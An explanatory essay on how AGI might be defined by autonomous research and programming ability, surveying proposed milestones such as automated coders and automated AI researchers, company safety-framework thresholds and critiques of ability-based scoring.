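# Defining AGI by autonomous research and programming ability, and the evidence for how near it is

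## What is AGI, and why judge it by research and programming?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. People disagree about which tasks count, whom to compare the AI with, and whether it must do the work in practice or only be able to. Some researchers and companies look in particular for AI that can write software and do research without human help. Some of them treat these abilities as the test of AGI itself. Others expect that an AI with both would soon produce AGI, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

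### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes the full passage in its briefing *AGI*.

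The people who popularized the term had not read him. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but preferred it to the alternatives. He still thinks "general" is a problem word, because no real intelligence will ever be totally general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates Legg's suggestion to 2001.

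The term AGI caught on partly as a complaint about the field of AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that around 2000 some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as the prime example, and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's work.

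The meaning of AGI then narrowed. Early tests included walking into a stranger's house and making coffee. Mitchell says that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, the common definitions stopped including physical tasks, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to the "economically valuable" part of that computer work, including coding. Judging AGI by programming and research narrows the meaning again, and a reader may fairly suspect that the standard keeps moving towards whatever machines already do best.

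### Why nobody agrees on a definition

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, says that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would likely give 100 related but different definitions. The level of ability required varies widely between definitions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, includes a table of examples in which one definition requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and another requires every human cognitive skill at a level above the smartest humans.

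More test results will not settle whether AGI has arrived, because the definitions measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) assessed a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, under several definitions. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It did not hold under a test profile modelled on human psychology or a measure of how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines had replaced labour. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not fit newer models, but the conflict between the measures does not depend on those verdicts.

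Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can announce that it has succeeded, which affects valuations and regulation. Some psychologists reject the concept altogether. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict with each other.

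Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that definitions matter enormously: in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that beat people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. The study also found that people with the same training, data and definition still reach very different conclusions.

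### Three families of definition

*Cognitive definitions* compare the machine with a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. The ten include reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and each is worth 10% of the total score. An AI that scores 100% is AGI; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

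*Economic definitions* are based on the work a machine can do. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like its focus on results over inner workings but raise two objections. Some things that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. Also, a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and law or custom could keep a capable machine out of the workplace. They would count the capability alone. METR also mentions cruder measures, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

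OpenAI has not always defined AGI in the same way. Its undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the cognitive family of definitions. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

*Research definitions* are based on whether AI can take over the discovery of new knowledge, above all knowledge of how to build better AI. OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 fits this type of definition. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". Under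 full automation, AI systems drive the entire process, but the report does not call this AGI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes a scale of AI autonomy, does something close to that by giving the label "AGI" to the level at which systems show "sustained, autonomous self-improvement".

A system that meets one kind of definition may not meet another. Most well-educated adults could not do original AI research, so a machine might score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests and still be no use as a researcher. An excellent automated researcher might also fail their memory tests.

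A scale can soften the yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues separate *performance* (how well a system does a task, compared with adults who have the relevant skill) from *generality* (how many tasks it does that well), and grade performance in steps above "No AI":

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
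| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso ("Exceptional" in a later version) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. A system that programs at a virtuoso level but performs below the median skilled adult on nearly everything else is therefore only an "Emerging AGI", the grade they gave ChatGPT in 2023. They think "Competent AGI" matches most earlier uses of "AGI". They treat autonomy separately, since how much a system does alone depends partly on how people choose to use it.

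Scientific American noted that the scheme does not list the tasks or specify how many of them make a system general. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of breadth because Morris and colleagues allow only two, narrow and general.

### Agents, harnesses and tests

Today's leading systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An *agent* is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the result and picks its next step, repeating this until the task ends. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

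The harness makes it hard to say what a test has measured. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They admit that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the harness, much as a person would be judged more intelligent with a calculator than without one.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like a school exam. A model's training data may have included the questions, and a high score does not guarantee that the model will perform well in real work. David Rein of METR told Science News that the benchmark results AI companies report are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about real-world ability.

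A *verifiable task* is one whose result a person or, ideally, a computer can check quickly and reliably. For example, code passes or fails its tests, and a program can check whether a proof written in a formal language is valid. Such tasks suit *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

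### Why research and programming?

The oldest reason for judging AGI by research and programming is that this work makes better AI. The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though other writers date it to 1964 or 1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good opens the essay by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In the key paragraph, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

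Good's machine is already better than everyone at everything before it starts designing better machines. Today's argument requires only a machine that is good at AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop. AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those add to the workforce again. Software improvements can feed back into research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but the share of the work that machines do in each cycle might be new. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to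 rapid gains.

Programming belongs in the same test because so much of AI research is programming. Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, look for bugs and make programs run faster. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get computing time.

Another reason to judge AGI by research and programming is that the results are often easy to check. AI R&D is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, which is one reason Chan and colleagues think it may be automated before most other work. These measures let outsiders evaluate a system, and they also let developers train it. Skills that are easy to score may well improve faster than others, so they could give a misleading picture of general progress. Some research is also hard to check. Scientists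 have no quick test for whether a question was worth asking, whereas engineers can catch bugs in their code by running a test suite.

Laboratories can also observe the change among their own staff. Chan and colleagues say that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and company researchers know which jobs suit a model. One researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but he was describing well-chosen tasks. However, the companies also have products to sell, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

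### Being AGI and leading to AGI

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do all of the laboratory's research and programming. Calling this system AGI is a claim about the breadth of its abilities, so it has to be judged by how well the system does everything else people do with their minds. If AGI is defined by research ability, the claim is almost automatically true, but a cognitive definition would require testing those other abilities separately.

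The other claim, that the system would soon *lead to* AGI, can be true even if the system is useless outside the laboratory. METR's briefing distinguishes the two claims by using the term "pre-AGI systems" for those that might automate much of AI R&D and so bring AGI closer. Testing this second claim requires evidence about the strength of Good's loop. Chan and colleagues list what might weaken it: ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single large training run can take three months or more. The experts at the Georgetown workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

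Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, its abilities might not improve evenly across fields. An AI agent can change training code, run it and quickly see whether the result improved, whereas in biology it may have to wait for a slow and noisy experiment. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. The step from automated AI research to AGI therefore assumes that progress in fields with fast, clear feedback will carry over to fields without it, which nobody has yet tested.

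## What milestones have been proposed, and what does each require?

AI companies and forecasters have proposed several milestones on the way to automated AI research. The least demanding is an assistant that finishes research tasks a person has chosen for it, and the most demanding is a system far better at research than anyone alive. Any ranking of them is rough because they measure different things: how long a task the AI can finish, whether it could replace the staff, its speed and cost, or how much faster AI improves once a company puts it to work.

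### OpenAI's research intern and automated AI researcher

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out two targets in October 2025: AI that does research at the level of an intern, and later AI that does "more advanced AI research". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would keep an experienced human researcher busy for a few days.

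"Well-defined" and "under human direction" make this a modest target, because a person picks the question, turns it into a clear task and may step in when the work goes wrong. In OpenAI's records, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, which the definition allows. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as agents taking on "bounded pieces of the workload" while people decide what needs doing.

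The definition includes a task length but no success rate, cost limit or list of tasks, so it is unclear whether a system that finishes one three-day task in ten counts as an intern. OpenAI decides using its own measurements, and it announced that it had met the definition in the same post that contains it. Outsiders could test a public model on research tasks of that length, but they would have to choose their own pass mark and could not test the unreleased models that OpenAI's researchers use.

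The automated AI researcher is a much more ambitious goal, and OpenAI has defined it more loosely. It should "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. OpenAI has replaced "direction" with "supervision", which could mean giving the system a question and checking its answer, or only approving a research plan that the system wrote itself.

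Journalists have described a more ambitious target than OpenAI's own sentence does. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took Altman's phrase "legitimate AI researcher" to mean AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that people currently set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It has not specified which of those jobs the automated researcher would take over, so nobody outside OpenAI could judge whether a given system qualifies.

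### The automated coder and the superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a programming milestone called the *automated coder*. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI.

The AI passes this test if the company would get more done without its engineers than without the AI. In the first case, researchers would tell the AI what to build, and in the second, engineers would go back to writing code by hand. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the AI need not match the best engineer, it can make up for failing at some jobs by doing well at others, and the researchers can direct it as closely as they like. No company is likely to run the experiment, so its managers would have to estimate the outcome, and outsiders would have to rely on that estimate.

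The *superhuman coder* is stricter. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, one of the studies behind *AI 2027*, set three conditions:

- The company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- Each agent would, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- All of these agents together would need only 5% of the company's computing budget.

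The agents must also handle code from any researcher's area of expertise. They must finish tasks 30 times as fast as a person, but they do not have to "think" 30 times as fast if they reach that speed by making fewer mistakes.

A company with 500 research engineers would need to run 500 × 30 = 15,000 agents. A job that takes its best engineer 20 eight-hour days would take one agent a little over five hours. If the work divided perfectly, the agents would produce as much as 15,000 × 30 = 450,000 top engineers, or 900 for every engineer the company employs. Each agent could use only 1/300,000 of the company's computing budget.

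Real work does not divide perfectly among agents. Agents that change the same piece of code interfere with each other, and an agent that needs the result of a long training run has to wait for the run to finish. The figure of 450,000 therefore describes the coding labour that would be available, and the company might struggle to use most of it.

The standard also depends on the company's headcount and computing budget. If the company laid off half its engineers, it would need 7,500 agents instead of 15,000, although the AI would be no better. Buying more chips would also make the standard easier to meet, because 5% of a larger computing budget could run more agents. To check a claim, an outsider would need the company's headcount, its computing budget and records of how fast its agents and its best engineer finish the same work. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a system that a company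 develops internally, so the public might not know it exists.

Lifland and Jurkovic include implementing experiments in their definition of a superhuman coder but exclude "ideation/prioritization", so people still come up with ideas and decide which to try first. They expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the "research taste" of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but did not require it.

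### What a coder would have to be able to do

The number of agents is a poor measure of how hard the coding is. Lifland and Jurkovic described the difficulty in a series of steps that start from top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that a computer can score. At first, the AI has to complete software projects that take people about a month, succeeding 80% of the time. It changes at most 10,000 lines in a codebase of up to 20,000, with clear instructions and tests to check its work. Later projects involve codebases of more than 500,000 lines.

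After that, the AI no longer has tests and gets only a vague description of what the project should deliver, so it has to work out for itself what a good result would be. A superhuman coder therefore needs some judgement, even though people still choose the research questions. In the remaining steps, the AI handles several connected projects at once, does the actual work of a leading AI company, and finally reaches the required speed and cost. Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for obstacles they had not thought of.

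Forecasters link these milestones to test results using the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The milestone definitions do not include a time horizon, so each forecaster has to decide how long is long enough. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median estimate of the required time horizon on an extension of METR's tests was 10 years, about 80 times the month and a half estimated by co-author Jurkovic using the same definition.

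Lifland's figure is so long partly because tests differ from real work. He estimated a horizon of six months on real tasks, timed with the best people working under strong incentives. He thought a model would need a far longer horizon to show the same ability on METR's tests, with METR's way of timing people.

He later chose an even longer requirement for the automated coder, about 125 years, and readers of the AI Futures Project's blog challenged it. One reader pointed out that a software engineer might do only ten years of programming in a career, and suggested that a month-long horizon at 80% reliability might already be enough for a superhuman coder. The project replied that a lower requirement was reasonable and that its model allowed for it. Another reader argued that METR had used a basic harness, whereas a company would build a better one that broke large projects into small, checkable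 pieces. The project accepted that this might justify lowering the requirement a bit.

A measured time horizon cannot show on its own that a company has reached either milestone. Someone must also judge how well the test tasks represent the company's work, and informed people disagree about that enough to put their estimated dates years apart.

### Superhuman researchers

*AI 2027* also defines milestones beyond coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best human researcher, but much faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. That work includes coming up with ideas and setting priorities, which the superhuman coder can leave to people. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at AI research than the best human.

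Neither would need human direction to do good research, though a company might still insist on it. Both would be harder to verify than a superhuman coder. A company can time a coding job and check the output in an afternoon. Checking whether a system chooses research questions better than the company's best scientist would mean waiting for the results of both sets of choices, and a few lucky guesses could mislead the company.

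### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which link certain abilities to stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed threshold for automated research. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it.

*Full substitution* requires Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. This covers more work than the superhuman coder, because scientists choose questions and interpret results. But it has no speed requirement and allows a much higher cost, so an AI workforce that cost four times as much as the human one would still count.

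The other is *dramatic acceleration*, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. Anthropic compares that rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so one caused only by buying more chips or hiring more people would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

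Doubling the rate of progress squares a year's gain rather than doubling it. For example, in a normal year a company might use 3 times as much computing power and make its methods 3 times as efficient, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, the company would fit two such years into one and reach 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's productivity might increase the rate by much less, since researchers would still compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

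Anthropic has changed the wording of its policy several times. In 2025, according to its record of revisions, the policy had separate levels for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up progress. The entry-level test was roughly comparable to OpenAI's intern milestone. Version 3.0, in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic corrected in April.

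Anthropic itself decides whether one of its models has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on its risk assessments. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, and the risk report covering that model has significant redactions, the report must be reviewed externally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review at other times.

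The word "expect" makes outside checks even harder. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Outsiders cannot measure a model that does not exist yet, and they have not seen the forecasts.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it only plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. The public cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid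 Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it improves on how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024 as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. With Anthropic's example figures, a year at five times the normal pace would bring a 59,000-fold effective scaleup (9⁵), compared with 81-fold (9²) at Anthropic's doubled pace.

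The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels much like Anthropic's. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost. Both companies revise their frameworks, so these 2025 wordings may not be the latest.

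| Milestone | What it tests | Human direction allowed | Who decides | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Task length, up to a few days | People choose and direct the tasks | OpenAI | Partly, but there is no agreed pass mark |
| OpenAI "High" (2025) | Help given to each researcher | Any amount | OpenAI | Only with internal data |
| Automated coder | Whether AI could replace the engineers | Researchers direct the AI | The company's managers, in a thought experiment | Hardly |
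| Superhuman coder | Number, speed and cost of agents | People choose the experiments | No named judge | Yes, with private staffing and computing data |
| Automated AI researcher | Ability to advance AI research | "Supervision", not defined further | OpenAI | Not without a clearer definition |
| Dramatic acceleration (Anthropic; similar at Google DeepMind) | Effect on AI progress | Any amount | The company | Partly, with private data |
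| Full substitution (Anthropic; similar at Google DeepMind) | Replacement of research staff, and cost | None from the staff replaced | The company | Only with internal access |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All research work, speed and cost | None needed | No named judge | Only slowly, by following its research |
| OpenAI "Critical" (2025) | Superhuman research or five times the pace | None needed for the research agent; any amount for the pace test | OpenAI | Partly, with private data |

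Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test a public model for the first. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories have to monitor themselves for the second, because outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

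### A brilliant coder with poor research judgement

A system could meet every numerical threshold in the superhuman coder definition and still choose research questions badly. If a company let it pick its own experiments, for example, one in fifty might produce something useful, compared with one in five for the company's human scientists.

This system would qualify as a research intern, because people give an intern its tasks. It would also qualify as an automated coder, because the company could do without its engineers, though it would still need its scientists. It would be a superhuman coder too, although Lifland and Jurkovic would be surprised if a superhuman coder had such poor research taste.

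It might qualify as OpenAI's automated AI researcher if having people supply the questions doesn't count as "supervision", but it would fail if the system has to set its own questions, as Fortune assumed.

The system would clearly fail Anthropic's full-substitution test. Without its scientists, the company would need ten times as many experiments for each useful result. Being able to write code easily would not solve this, because running the experiments takes computing power. The system would not be a superhuman AI researcher either.

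The same system could still meet Anthropic's dramatic-acceleration test if the scientists stayed and chose the questions. Suppose that coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed to finish a research project, and that the system does this part 30 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/30).

Projects go only 1.4 times as fast if coding takes 30% of the time, and 2.4 times as fast if it takes 60%. The speed-up reaches 2 when coding takes about 52%, and OpenAI's factor of 5 only at about 83%. These figures assume that AI progress speeds up as much as the projects do, and that the company does not use the faster coding to run more experiments at once. Doing so could raise the pace further, until the company ran short of chips or its scientists ran short of good questions.

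## Would a machine that can research and program be generally intelligent?

A system could pass most of the milestones above without being able to follow a film, calm an angry customer or remember yesterday's conversation. Whether to call it AGI depends on three questions that people often treat as one: whether an AGI has to be able to program and do research, whether those abilities are enough, and whether a system that had them could develop the abilities it lacks through further research.

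An imaginary *narrow researcher* helps distinguish these questions. It writes AI research code better than any person and has good ideas for experiments. But it works only with text, forgets each project when the project ends, and has never done any other kind of work.

### The case that these abilities are enough

Researchers can't fully prepare for their work, because they have to pick a problem, plan an approach, work out why an experiment failed and change the plan, often in situations that no textbook describes. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, bases his definition of AGI on this kind of adaptability. He counts a system as an AGI if it "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist", and calls such a system an *artificial scientist*. It must prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments, which requires autonomy, motives, the ability to learn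 what causes what, and a balance between exploring and using what it already knows. AI researchers usually treat planning, classification and learning by trial and error as separate problems, but Bennett's artificial scientist would have to do all three.

Programming strengthens the case because a system could write software to make up for abilities it lacks. A system that forgets things could write a database for its notes, and one that cannot hear could train a small model to transcribe speech. On this view, the system could eventually gain any missing ability by writing a program for it.

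The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes the boldest version of the argument in its essay *2026: This is AGI*. The firm defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and says that agents able to work for long stretches already have it, starting with coding agents. It lists three ingredients: knowledge from training, reasoning, and iteration, which means trying something, noticing the mistake and trying again. Sequoia writes as an investor addressing founders who might build businesses on such agents, and it says it has no authority to propose a technical definition.

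Its main example is a recruiting task rather than a programming one. A founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, but job titles don't show who is good at the work, so it switches to conference talks. It then checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and chooses a woman whose employer has just laid off marketing staff. After 31 minutes, it has drafted her an email.

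If agents can reliably do this, they have a skill that no test suite could have taught them directly. But the story ends with the draft, without saying whether the candidate was suitable or even replied. The general argument is also incomplete. Sequoia points out that agents can now work alone for hours and fix their own mistakes, as intelligent people can, but this is only one of many traits that intelligent people have. The firm also concedes that agents still hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach.

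Bennett's definition is harder to meet than the phrase "artificial scientist" suggests. It depends on the range of situations a system can adapt to, not on how many good papers it produces. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some additional ones. The narrow researcher may beat every human scientist at machine learning, but those scientists can also teach a class, run a laboratory and bring up children. The narrow researcher would meet Bennett's standard only if the abilities behind its research worked equally well elsewhere.

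### Scoring ten abilities

The ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows what a machine good only at research and programming would lack. Programming is not one of the ten parts, so a model could go from very bad at programming to the best in the world without directly gaining a point. Perfect mathematics earns only 10 points out of 100.

The last column below is an illustration in which the narrow researcher gets full marks wherever text might be enough. This is generous, since some of the knowledge and reasoning tests use pictures.

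| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Narrow researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 0 |
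| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **55** |

The world's best AI researcher would score slightly below GPT-5 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In August 2026, the test's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published results may be a poor guide to current models.

The narrow researcher scores 55, and only 10 of the 45 points it loses are for missing long-term storage. It loses the other 35 on vision, hearing, the parts of working memory that involve images and sound, and the speed tests it fails. Memory accounts for more of GPT-5's shortfall, at 22 of the 43 points it lost. Of those, 10 were for storage, 6 for working memory and 6 for retrieval, where it often made things up.

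A defender of the narrow researcher could object that these tests penalize it for not being human. A blind or deaf person would also lose points on them, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines. The objection is strongest for the senses and weaker for memory, because a person who could form no new memories would struggle in almost any job.

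The method of combining the scores is also disputable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, yet they calculate the total by adding the ten scores. If the total were the lowest of the ten, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the narrow researcher would all get zero. Aguilera Briones points out that the psychological theory specifies the list of abilities, but whoever designs the test must choose the weights, the memory conditions and the method of combining scores. Hendrycks and colleagues admit much of this. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would suffer from "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

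Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. They list ten faculties of their own, including attention, learning, social cognition and *metacognition*, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Testers would compare the system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. So far Burnell and colleagues have published only made-up profiles to show how this would work. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would fail at some real tasks that most people can do, so by their standard excellent research ability could not make up for very poor social skills.

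### Can notes replace memory?

Engineers can work around a model's poor memory by putting old material into its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time, or by connecting it to a search tool that fetches relevant documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions". Long contexts are expensive and can overload the model's attention, and they fail when a task builds up days or weeks of material. Search can find a fact in a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not think it replaces a memory that grows with experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as the model works. The essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

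The reply is that it shouldn't matter how a system remembers, as long as it does. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, tools included. Bennett reaches a similar position by a more abstract route. He writes success as

f₃(f₂(f₁)),

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns software into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Changing the hardware or the environment can change the result while the software stays the same. Bennett concludes that nobody can sensibly call the software intelligent on its own.

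This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves a practical test for the notes to pass.

A memory aid has to supply the right information when it is needed. One item in Hendrycks and colleagues' test is whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. The narrow researcher deserves the points if it keeps a notebook and consults it whenever an old lesson applies, but not if it saves a correction and later repeats the mistake without checking its notes.

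A system that could build a tool does not yet have the ability the tool would provide. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, argued that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. OpenAI had announced a proposed proof of a famous mathematical problem in the same week that it released its model GPT-6 Astra, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. By the same reasoning, the narrow researcher cannot hear until it trains a speech model and connects it to itself, and it is then the combined system that can hear. The argument that software can fill any gap is therefore a prediction about what the system might become.

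### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, objects to judging intelligence by skill. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues, according to Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026), that a developer can achieve good performance on a task by using enough data or tuning a system to that task, so the result reveals little about how the system would cope with something new.

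Suppose two systems both solve 90% of the problems in a programming test, one after practising on a million similar problems and the other after practising on a hundred. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. The narrow researcher's record would not show which kind of system it was. To find out, someone would have to give it an unfamiliar subject, with no more preparation than a person gets, and see how quickly it learned.

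Critics have questioned whether learning efficiency can be measured. Bennett notes that Chollet's formal version relies on a mathematical measure of simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. That length depends on the machine that runs the program, so Bennett considers the measure highly subjective. The forum post *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* suggests that learning to drive in a few dozen hours, spotting the rule in a puzzle from two examples and settling into a new job may be different skills. If they are, a machine could learn quickly in one field and slowly in another, and a single figure for its efficiency would be misleading.

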